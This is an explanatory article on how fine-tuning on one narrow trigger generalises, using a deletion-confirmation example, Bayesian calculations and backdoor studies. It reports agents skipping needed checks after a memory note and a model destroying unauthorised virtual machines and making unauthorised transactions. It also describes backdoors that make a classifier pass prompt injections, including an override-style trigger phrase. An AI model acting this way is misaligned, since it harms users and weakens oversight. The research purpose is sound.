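# Training on one trigger: how narrow fine-tuning on a proxy generalises

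## Triggers, proxies and the behaviour a trainer wants

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies fine-tune large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make them follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or keep to a certain style. The examples cannot cover every situation in which the developer wants the new behaviour, and sometimes they cover only one kind. The developer then relies on the model to generalise, which means extending what it learned to cases it never saw. The model may generalise too little, so that the new behaviour appears only in cases like the examples, or too much, so that its behaviour also changes in situations the developer never considered.

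Suppose a developer is building an assistant that can edit files, send email and make payments on a user's computer. The developer wants it to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, but the only available training data are a few thousand conversations about permanently deleting files, in all of which the assistant asks first. After fine-tuning, a user tells the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. Whether it asks for confirmation depends on what it learned from the deletion conversations, and the developer could not control that directly.

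### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with the responses a good assistant would give. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

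Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. The loss falls as the model gives the supplied response a higher probability. The sum runs over the response only. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that trainers set the loss on all other tokens to zero so that the model learns to write the assistant's reply rather than predict the user's question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, extends this rule to text that tools insert into an agent's transcript, such as search results.

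In the deletion example, the word "delete" is in the user's message. The loss has no terms for the tokens in that message, but the message still affects the loss because the probability of each response token depends on it. Nothing in the formula specifies that the model should ask for confirmation because an action is irreversible. Any way of using the prompt that makes the confirmation question more probable will lower the loss.

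Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of giving it responses to copy. Each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of $r(x, y)$ over the responses $y$ that the model generates to a prompt $x$. The score may come from a program, such as one that tests code, or from a second model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name covers. In that method, people compare responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to predict a single number for how well a response matches human preference. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, stresses that this number is only as good as the comparisons behind it.

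Both methods can train all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 hold about 65,500 between them. LoRA often loses little performance despite training far fewer numbers, and Thinking Machines Lab's guide to LoRA reports that it performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. But LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't interchangeable, even when they score equally on the trained task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that they leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a result about how a behaviour spreads under one needs to be checked under the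 other.

### Trigger, target category, transfer and spillover

A trigger is a feature of the input that accompanies the trained behaviour. It can be a word, a topic, a format or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). In the deletion data, the obvious trigger is a request to delete a file. A model can also learn a trigger that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model later gave some harmful answers to questions that mentioned fishing or the sea, but none to the ordinary versions of the same questions.

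The target category is the full set of situations in which the trainer wants the behaviour. For the assistant, these are irreversible actions, and someone has to decide which actions count. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists actions for which a coding agent should get confirmation, including deleting files, dropping database tables, force-pushing (which can overwrite the shared copy of a project) and sending messages. The list also includes commenting on a project's issue page, because other people see the comment even though the commenter can usually remove it. A developer who adopted this list would have a target category slightly wider than irreversible actions.

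A proxy is a case or signal that the trainer uses in place of what they care about. Deletion is a proxy for irreversible action in general. Write $T$ for the target category, $D$ for the part of it that the training data cover, and $M$ for the situations in which the model shows the behaviour after training. Then:

- Transfer is the behaviour appearing in $M \cap (T \setminus D)$, that is, in cases inside the target category that training left out. A case from $T \setminus D$ that the developer keeps for testing is a held-out trigger.
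- Spillover is the behaviour appearing in $M \setminus T$, outside the target category altogether. The word also covers a related behaviour that turns up there, as when a model that OpenAI had trained to give wrong car-maintenance advice answered a request for quick money with "Rob a bank", an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) of what researchers call emergent misalignment.

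The assistant's developer wants $M = T$, but other trainers want $M = D$. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes backdoor training, which teaches a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger is present, and two more benign relatives: marking a model so its owner can identify it later, and locking a capability behind a password. In all three cases, the trainer wants the behaviour to stay on the trigger, so transfer is a failure. Backdoor studies are therefore relevant to the assistant too, though a result that is a success for a backdoor is a failure for the assistant. They also give reason to doubt simple rules about transfer, since *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that under the same training procedure one trigger phrase generalised widely to similar phrases while another barely generalised.

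An agent can apply a lesson too broadly even when its weights don't change. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied agents that keep notes between sessions. They distinguish the situations in which a lesson is warranted from those in which the agent acts on it, which is the same comparison as $T$ against $M$. During a small coding chore, such as removing a stale to-do file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In later high-stakes sessions, the share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a needed check rose from under 1% to between 66% and 81%. The chores all involved code, but the rates were about as high in everyday tasks. This is evidence about how models interpret a single instruction, and fine-tuning may behave differently. The result is almost the reverse of the deletion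 example, in which the developer hopes that "ask first" will generalise from files to payments, because here "don't ask" generalised when it wasn't meant to.

### Three assistants that fit the same data

Fine-tuning that works perfectly on the deletion conversations could still produce at least three different assistants. One asks whenever it sees the word "delete", another asks before every irreversible action, and a third asks before doing anything.

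| What the user requests | Can the user undo it? | Asks at the word "delete" | Asks before irreversible actions | Asks before everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete this folder permanently" | No | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| "Delete this picture", by moving it to the Trash | Yes | Asks | Acts | Asks |
| "Clean the folder", by erasing its contents | No | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| "Pay this invoice" | No | Acts | Asks | Asks |
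| "Rename this file" | Yes | Acts | Acts | Asks |

Only the top row resembles the training data, and all three behave alike there, so they could have exactly the same training loss. The developer can tell them apart only by looking at the other rows.

An assistant that checks with the user only when it sees the word "delete" will make two kinds of mistake. It will interrupt over a picture that the user could restore from the Trash, and it will erase a folder without asking because the user said "clean". The second mistake is realistic. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, that "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can hide commands that destroy data.

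Such an assistant can still score well on a benchmark. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios about when an agent should ask before acting. Pochampally also wrote a three-line rule that mostly looks for risky words. The rule agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of the scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models in the study. But when 48 pairs of scenarios differed in a single feature, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of them. This shows that a rule can agree with people fairly often while mostly ignoring the features that matter. Pochampally built the rule as a counterexample after seeing the benchmark, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuned models work this way.

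A model that asks for permission before every action is safer but of little use, because a user who must approve every renamed file could just as easily rename the files. OpenAI treats unnecessary asking as a fault in its own right. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes, among the behaviours the company monitors for, asking for permission when the task is already clear and no policy calls for it.

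The wanted behaviour, asking across the category and otherwise getting on with the work, is at least partly attainable. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before actions that affect the world, such as purchases and emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 99.9% or more of those involving payments, high-stakes messages or changes to permissions. These figures cover only cases where the agent should have asked, so they don't show whether it also asks too often. OpenAI's examples also span more than one kind of action, while the developer's data covers only deletion.

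A model's good conduct with files can be a poor guide to its conduct in the rest of the category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in deliberately tricky workplace tasks. Without a written policy on when to ask, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of the relevant tests and made unauthorised transactions in 38.0%. The two figures come from different tasks, and OpenAI did not train Sol on deletions alone, so the gap does not measure transfer. But anyone who had tested only for destructive actions would have badly underestimated how often Sol made unauthorised transactions.

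### A stand-in input and a stand-in score

"Proxy" can mean a stand-in input or a stand-in score. The deletion example so far involves only the first. The developer shows the right behaviour, but just in deletion requests, which stand in for the wider category of irreversible actions. A stand-in score is a measurable quantity that the trainer rewards in place of the real goal. For example, a developer could have training tasks for every kind of irreversible action and give the model a point each time it asked a question before acting. The tasks would then cover the whole category, but the model would also earn points for vague questions and for questions the user had already answered.

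OpenAI combined a narrow trigger with a proxy when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent. The company had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while the models were working. It therefore used reinforcement learning with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The conflicting edits represented all the situations in which an agent might destroy data, and not reverting them was a proxy for the care that OpenAI wanted.

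Several lessons would earn that reward equally well. The model might learn to protect any data that a user would miss, to leave alone anything that changes during a task, or only to avoid the usual commands for undoing edits. OpenAI also built a test of whether models preserve users' changes, which closely resembles the training situation. On a test of this kind, the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding overwrites. In one incident that OpenAI published from its internal use of Sol, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. One incident can't show that the overwrite training failed to transfer, and OpenAI describes the overall rate of such behaviour as low, but a test about overwritten edits would miss this sort of case.

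Training on a stand-in input leaves it unclear where the behaviour will appear, which the trainer can address by using more varied situations. A stand-in score can reward behaviours other than the intended one, so the remedy is a better measure. In both cases, the trainer has to consider what other rules fit the training evidence. In the deletion example, the model could have learned to ask whenever it sees the word "delete". The coding agent could have learned never to touch a file that somebody else has edited. Using a score adds a further problem, because reinforcement learning keeps trying new outputs and strengthens whichever ones score well, including those that exploit a gap between the score and the goal (Goodhart's law).

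### Why developers train on one proxy

Developers often can't collect examples from the whole target category, even though that seems the obvious approach. Some irreversible actions are rare in ordinary use, and developers can't let a half-trained model practise them for real, for example by making payments. They could use simulations instead, but they would have to build one for each setting, such as a bank, a mail server and a shop.

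File deletions, by contrast, are easy to stage in a disposable folder, and users regularly report real failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects public complaints about coding agents, including one that deleted years of teaching materials while reorganising a folder and one that erased a Mac user's entire home directory. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that most often the model was running without protections, tried to redefine the setting that points to the home directory, and deleted the directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI counted only "a handful" of cases, but each one comes with a clear account of what went wrong, which a developer can turn into training data.

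Labels also cost money, and they get less reliable as the category widens, because every new kind of action the developer adds brings more cases on which sensible people disagree. Pochampally recruited three annotators, all computer-science students with AI experience, and all three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios. Even on the simple choice between acting and not acting, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.543, where 1 is perfect.

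A proxy is also convenient when a program can score it. A script can check whether the user's edits survived by comparing a folder before and after a task, and can do this for thousands of attempts at almost no cost. No comparable script exists for checking whether that particular user would have wanted to be asked.

Improvement on a proxy can also carry over to the behaviour a trainer wants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had turned failures observed in use into test scenarios, and that models which improved on those scenarios later behaved more safely in production. The company had also trained its models to remember instructions over long tasks and added active monitoring, so these changes may explain some of the improvement in production.

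## Working out what one trigger leaves undecided

An assistant that reacts to the word "delete" fits the deletion conversations as well as one that asks before every irreversible action. Machine-learning researchers call a problem like this underspecified, meaning that many solutions fit it equally well. For example, the equation $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in it favours $x = 3$ over $x = 4$.

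D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to the whole procedure that turns data into a model. They call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. So the usual test, on deletion conversations set aside from training, won't help the developer work out which of these models the procedure returned.

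D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found it in all of them. They varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights. The resulting models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

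A more familiar fault is data that reward the wrong rule. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. The deletion data do not have this problem, because the intended rule fits them perfectly.

### The deletion example as a calculation

Suppose that fine-tuning could leave the assistant with any one of five rules about when to ask for confirmation. Give each rule a prior weight, meaning the chance that the model would settle on it if the data left the choice open. The weights here are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of a rule $h$ after a set of training examples $X$:

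$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

For now, let $P(X \mid h)$ be 1 if rule $h$ produces the trained response in every example and 0 if it fails in any. Each example then removes the rules it contradicts, and the division makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again. The chance that the assistant asks in a new situation is the total weight of the remaining rules under which it would ask.

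| The assistant asks | After "delete the file" | Adding "wipe the disk" | Adding "send a payment" | Adding "list the files", without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the word "delete" | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before destroying data | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Before irreversible actions | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Before every tool action | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| At every message | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0 |
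| **Chance of asking before a payment** | **0.40** | **0.67** | **1** | **1** |
| **Chance of asking before reading a file** | **0.20** | **0.33** | **0.50** | **0** |

After training on one trigger, all five rules remain possible and keep their prior weights. Three of them cover payments, so the chance that training has produced an assistant that asks before payments is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40. This is not the share of payments it will ask about, because under each rule it asks either always or never.

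"Wipe the disk" doesn't contain the word "delete", so it removes the first rule and raises the chance of transfer to the held-out trigger, publishing a post, to 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The third example, a payment, destroys no data, so it removes the second rule. Every surviving rule covers publishing a post, so transfer is certain. But the chance that the assistant asks before reading a file has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.50, because the added triggers removed only narrow rules. The contrast case, in which the assistant lists files without asking, removes the two broad rules.

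The choice of examples matters more than their number. "Send a payment" contradicts both narrow rules, so the developer could have left out "wipe the disk". Training on just the deletion example and the contrast case would have removed the two broadest rules, both of which cover payments, and lowered the chance of asking before a payment from 0.40 to 0.25. A better contrast case would be "delete this picture", where the assistant moves the picture to the Trash without asking. This would remove the word rule as well as the two broad ones, and the chance would be 0.50.

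Choosing such examples takes knowledge that the original data don't contain. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that score similarly on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The number of such models it can produce indicates how far the data are from determining a single solution. The paper suggests adding more information about the task. For example, rotating training images may help a model to recognise flowers but not traffic signs. Whoever rotates the images has to know that an upside-down flower is still the same flower, just as the developer has to know that moving a picture to the Trash is reversible.

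The calculation depends on invented starting weights and an invented list of rules. If the word rule had started at 0.10 and the intended rule at 0.50, the chance of asking before a payment after the same single trigger would have been 0.70. The final column would not change, because elimination doesn't depend on the weights. But the final column does depend on the list being complete. A sixth rule, "ask before deleting, wiping or paying", would fit all four examples but fail to ask before publishing a post.

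### Why repetition narrows a concept for people

A person who saw a thousand deletion requests and nothing else would probably suspect that the lesson was about deletion. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied this kind of inference in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* by teaching 22 adults invented words. A participant might see a picture of a Dalmatian labelled "fep" and then pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. After one example, participants chose 76% of the pictures that matched at the level of "dog" (the figure also covers similar tests with vegetables and vehicles). They chose 16% after three Dalmatians and 91% after three different kinds of dog.

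The second and third Dalmatians don't contradict the idea that "fep" means "dog", so under the elimination rule above they would change nothing. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the result by supposing that people treat the examples as random draws from the concept. If a concept has $|h|$ members and each is equally likely to turn up, the probability of seeing a particular series of $n$ examples is

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

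This is the size principle, by which a learner favours smaller concepts among those that fit the examples, and favours them more strongly with each example. If one concept has 10 members and another has those 10 plus 190 more, each example drawn from the smaller concept multiplies the odds in its favour by 20, so three examples multiply them by 8,000. A learner who initially thought the larger concept 100 times as likely would then favour the smaller one by 80 to 1. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports support for the principle across a diverse set of data.

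The size principle still needs a prior. If a learner started by giving equal weight to every possible set of objects, it would always choose the set containing only the examples, and so would never generalise. People avoid this because they start by giving almost no weight to most sets, such as "all dogs except Labradors".

Suppose there are 10 kinds of deletion request and 200 kinds of irreversible action. A learner who assumed that the developer had drawn examples at random from the target category would move sharply towards "deletions only" after seeing three deletion requests. The developer chose deletions only because they were easy to stage, so this inference would be a mistake.

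### Why a loss on responses gives no such push

The probability of a training example, made up of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, has two factors:

$$P(x, y \mid h) = P(x \mid h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

The size principle comes entirely from the first factor, the probability of seeing this prompt if $h$ were the rule. A loss on responses alone contains only the second factor. When the prompt is a deletion request, the narrow rule and the broad rule make the confirmation question equally probable, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1. After a thousand such requests it is $1^{1000}$, which is still 1. The repeats don't change the odds, so the choice between the rules depends on their prior weights. The same holds for reinforcement learning if every prompt is a deletion request, because the reward depends only on how the model responds to the prompts it gets.

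*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compared generative and discriminative learners on an artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order, always with the label "grammatical", and never in the second. The generative model estimated how often each verb occurs in each order, so the absence counted as evidence and the model classed the missing combination as ungrammatical. The discriminative model, a logistic regression, learned only to predict the label from the sentence, much as a loss on responses trains a model only to predict the reply. It had no examples of the combination, so its prediction depended on how the verb and the word order had been labelled elsewhere. The second order had been grammatical in 27 of 30 examples and the verb in 18 of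 24, and the model classed the combination as grammatical.

People can learn in either way. In Hsu and Griffiths (2016), *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, two groups of adults received the same sentences and the same information about which were grammatical. One group learned that an adult speaker of the language had produced the grammatical sentences, and overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination. The other group guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then got feedback, and most accepted the combination. Beliefs about sampling also affect what people infer from varied examples, according to *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*.

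Language models do learn from absence when the loss covers the text in which something is absent. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", although hardly anyone is corrected on this. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, compared 20 verbs that, like "donate", have one dominant alternative to the unusual form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. For LLaMA-2 7B, the unusual form was less probable than the usual one by an average of 2.36 bits per word in the first group and 0.91 in the second. They also fine-tuned models on text with altered frequencies, and the models' preferences shifted as predicted.

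In pretraining, nearly every token counts towards the loss, so seeing one form often makes the alternatives less likely. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect on the assistant's replies. If the assistant always asks "Shall I go ahead?", other ways of asking become less likely. But the absence of payment requests from the prompts has no such effect. Even if the developer applied the loss to the prompts too, the model would learn to expect deletion requests, not to make payments without asking. To apply the size principle, we would also have to assume that the prompts are a random sample of the situations in which the assistant should ask.

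### Where the prior weights come from

Researchers can measure which rules a model prefers by fine-tuning it on deliberately ambiguous data. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports experiments in which a linguistic rule and a simple surface rule fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The researchers first checked that a model could represent both features, since otherwise its choice wouldn't reveal a preference, and then scored how far it followed each rule. For models that chose the surface rule, they added examples that supported only the linguistic rule, and counted a model as closer to the linguistic rule if it needed fewer of these examples to switch. The assistant's developer could run a similar test by fine-tuning on deletions and then testing on payments and on pictures moved to the Trash, and the results would be a better guide than invented weights.

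Models that look alike before fine-tuning can generalise very differently after it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task involving angles between cities. In the training examples, the cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the generalisation test mixed the two. Although the models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, their best accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. On new examples of the kind used in training, the median model scored 89%, and models that never generalised to mixed examples did as well as those that did.

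The random seed used in fine-tuning usually mattered much less than the one used in pretraining. The difference came from how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park added the cities' true coordinates to the network's internal activity, average accuracy on mixed cases rose from 17% to 90%, while scrambled coordinates gave no improvement. The experiment separates the effect of the pretrained model from that of the fine-tuning data, which is very hard to do with a commercial model trained only once. However, a task about cities on a map is very different from an assistant's judgement about payments.

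How a model generalises also depends on how it learns from the examples. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that they usually generalised more flexibly from the prompt. So an assistant that handles payments well when its prompt contains a few deletion examples may not do so after fine-tuning on the same examples.

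How much influence pretraining should have depends on the task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuning that largely keeps the pretrained features with fine-tuning that learns new ones. Models generalised best by keeping the pretrained features when the new task used exactly the same features as pretraining, but learning new ones was better when the two tasks shared no features.

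Later training can also erase a leaning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, extra training on misaligned documents made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. A developer therefore needs to measure a model's leanings on the exact version that will be fine-tuned, and test again after any later stage of training.

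### What repeated examples still do

A neural network has a great many weights, not a list of five rules with one switched on. A single prompt can activate several features, each of which makes the confirmation question a little more or less likely, so an assistant may ask before some payments and not others. Learning is also gradual, so repeated examples can have an effect even when they rule nothing out.

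A simple model shows how, using the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that the assistant asks. Suppose that before fine-tuning it asks 2% of the time, a log-odds of −3.9, and that fine-tuning raises this to 99% on deletion requests, a log-odds of 4.6. The gain of 8.5 is split between two features of the request, the word "delete" and the fact that the action is irreversible. A payment request has only the second feature, so it receives only that feature's share.

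| Share of the gain that goes to irreversibility | Asks before a payment when it asks before 99% of deletions | Asks before a payment when it asks before 99.9% of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 59% | 82% |
| One fifth | 10% | 15% |

More deletion conversations move the assistant from the middle column to the right-hand one. They make it more likely to ask before a payment, although they contain no new information about payments. The share matters far more, and it depends on how readily the model already picks up each feature. An uneven split like this may partly explain why one backdoor phrase generalised widely to similar phrases while another, trained the same way, barely did.

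Repeats also bring diminishing returns. Each example shifts the log-odds in proportion to $1 - p$, so an example that the assistant already gets right 99% of the time has about a hundredth of the effect it had at the start. In the bottom row, the assistant asks before only 10% of payments, so a payment example would still have a large effect.

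## When the behaviour sticks to the trigger

Besides the word "delete", a request such as "permanently delete this folder" contains "permanently", is short and is an order. Each of these features could accompany the confirmation question throughout the training data, so a model that ties its new behaviour closely to the trigger may tie it to a feature the developer never thought about. Researchers can find out which one by training a model on an artificial trigger and then changing the trigger piece by piece.

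### One word or the whole phrase

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an experiment of this kind with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. The model learned to label messages either as harmless or as prompt injections, which are messages meant to hijack an AI system. In a small share of the training examples, a prompt injection began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and had the label "harmless". The test then put 42 different openings in front of prompt injections. These are some of the results for the model with the most trigger examples:

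| Opening | Injections labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| The exact reference from training | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

Almost any mention of an RFC triggered the behaviour, while references to other standards mostly did not, even though they had the same layout. The original hypothesis was that the model would learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number. A trainer who wanted the behaviour for technical references in general would have seen it transfer very well to new RFC numbers but very little to anything else.

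With fewer examples, the behaviour stayed closer to the exact string. After 20 examples with the trigger, the exact reference produced the behaviour 53% of the time, and other RFC references with section numbers did so 26% of the time. After 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. More examples therefore spread this model's behaviour from one reference to similar ones, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum's participants narrowed the meaning of "fep" as they saw more Dalmatians. The model's result fits the log-odds account, in which repeats strengthen every feature the examples share.

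A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", worked 79% of the time on average over three training runs, against 100% for the RFC reference after the same number of examples. In one of those runs, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing the code at the end or replacing "authorized" with "approved" lowered this only to 78%, but putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated openings worked at most 3% of the time. The model seems to have learned a feature made up of several words that barely extends beyond close variants of the phrase.

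The proposed explanation is that "RFC" is a rare token, so the model could attach the whole behaviour to it, while the second phrase has no single word that stands out. This is only a hypothesis, because the phrases also differ in length and meaning. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on the same RFC examples, attached the behaviour to "per", one of the most common words in the phrase. In the two runs where it learned the trigger reliably, openings that began with a lowercase "per" triggered the behaviour 84–90% of the time on average, compared with 6–10% for other openings. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" triggered it, because Llama's first token for "perfunctory" is "per".

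So the feature that the behaviour becomes tied to depends on both the trigger and the pretrained model. A developer who reads the training data can list the possible features but can't tell which one a given model will learn.

### Short phrases that leak

In the RFC experiment, the behaviour stayed within a recognisable range of inputs, but with some triggers it is hardly confined at all. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine trigger phrases by fine-tuning a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The trained behaviour was to pass the user's question to an outside server instead of answering it directly.

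Phrases that looked like standard task instructions, such as "You are a SQL expert. Given the following database schema", confined the behaviour best. The models showed it on 94–95% of prompts with the phrase and 0–18% of prompts without it. Short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" barely confined it. The behaviour appeared on 28–29% of prompts without them, close to the 32% rate for a model trained to use the server on every kind of prompt.

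Lai and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that length matters more than rarity, since the medical phrases are rare in general text and still leaked. Length can't be the full explanation, because "presents to the emergency department" leaked even though it is longer than "Answer Choices: (A)", which was among the clean triggers. The clean phrases also had a fixed layout and appeared in predictable places in the prompt, and either of these might have helped the model recognise them.

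These results suggest two risks for the assistant's developer. Because "delete" is a short, ordinary word, the confirmation habit might spread to requests unrelated to deletion. But if a script generated the training conversations and every one opens with the same long instruction, the habit might depend on that instruction and disappear when a real user leaves it out.

### A behaviour that returns in later training

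Lai and colleagues' main finding is that ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data made models use the outside server far more often. After supervised fine-tuning, the models used it on only 0–0.2% of prompts. After reinforcement learning, they used it on 40–98% of the prompts from that training and 13–30% of held-out ones. The server returned correct answers, so responses that used it earned a higher reward than the model's own attempts.

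The change came late and suddenly. In one run, Qwen3-8B never used the server on its training prompts during the first 144 steps, but used it almost every time by step 300. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model whose fine-tuning data contained fewer examples of the behaviour, the behaviour did not increase in 600 steps. Two models can therefore both score near zero on a test and still differ in ways the test does not detect.

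Reinforcement learning also mostly kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. In a version of the experiment with a trigger phrase, Qwen3-8B's rate of the behaviour rose from about 1% to 30% on held-out prompts containing the phrase and stayed at zero on prompts without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the final rates were about 73% with the phrase and 7% without it.

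The experiment depends on an unusual arrangement where the planted behaviour earned a large reward. Asking for confirmation may well lower the reward instead, for example if the assistant's next training stage consists of tasks with no user to reply. The habit could then fade even though nobody meant to remove it.

### Sticking and overflowing

A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. It can be a whole kind of text, as Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models as classifiers. Each prompt contained a question and a conversation to judge. For example, the question might be whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack. The model answered with a single token, and the loss covered only that token. Training on one question led to two failures:

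- **Sticking** means continuing with the old task when the prompt sets a new one. Martin and Roger asked a model trained on harmful conversations whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.
- **Overflowing** means applying a wider category than the prompt describes. A model trained to flag cyber harm also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when the question was only about cyberattacks.

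The training data explain both. The question was the same in every example, so the model could reach a low loss by judging the conversation and ignoring the question. The harmless examples covered topics such as computer security courses and network defence. None of them paired another kind of harm with the answer "no", so the rule "harmful" fitted the data as well as the rule "cyber harm".

However, the models' accuracy held up when Martin and Roger paraphrased the question or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0, so the models had not simply memorised a prompt. Training on cyber harm also made them better at spotting dangerous actions in the records of AI agents, giving 75% of the improvement that came from training on that task directly. The same widening probably causes both this useful transfer and overflowing, and which term applies depends on what the trainer wanted.

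Further training on general instruction-following data largely corrected both failures, but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. In one comparison, Martin and Roger used 3,000 classification examples, each contributing one token to the loss, and 200,000 instruction examples averaging about 4,000 tokens. Shuffling the two sets together diluted the classification training. Training on classification first and instructions second kept most of the benefit of the classification training in models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They also had each model write its own responses to the instructions, so that the second stage wouldn't teach it a new style.

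A standard benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem. After training on 42,000 cyber-harm examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 0.854 before. IFEval doesn't contain conversations like those in the training data, and sticking appeared only in such conversations.

### Accidental triggers in large models

Commercial assistants learn from many datasets at once, and the wording and layout of each dataset can become triggers by accident. This can happen even though training on many datasets ought to make it harder for a model to ignore its prompt. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) named the problem in *Chunky Post-Training*, after the separate chunks of data that developers combine. They built one tool that searches for prompts that lead a model to use a familiar behaviour in the wrong place, and another that traces such behaviour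 back to the training data.

Claude Haiku 4.5, asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Its reaction depended on small details of wording. It rejected the sum in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, sometimes treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as an amusing riddle.

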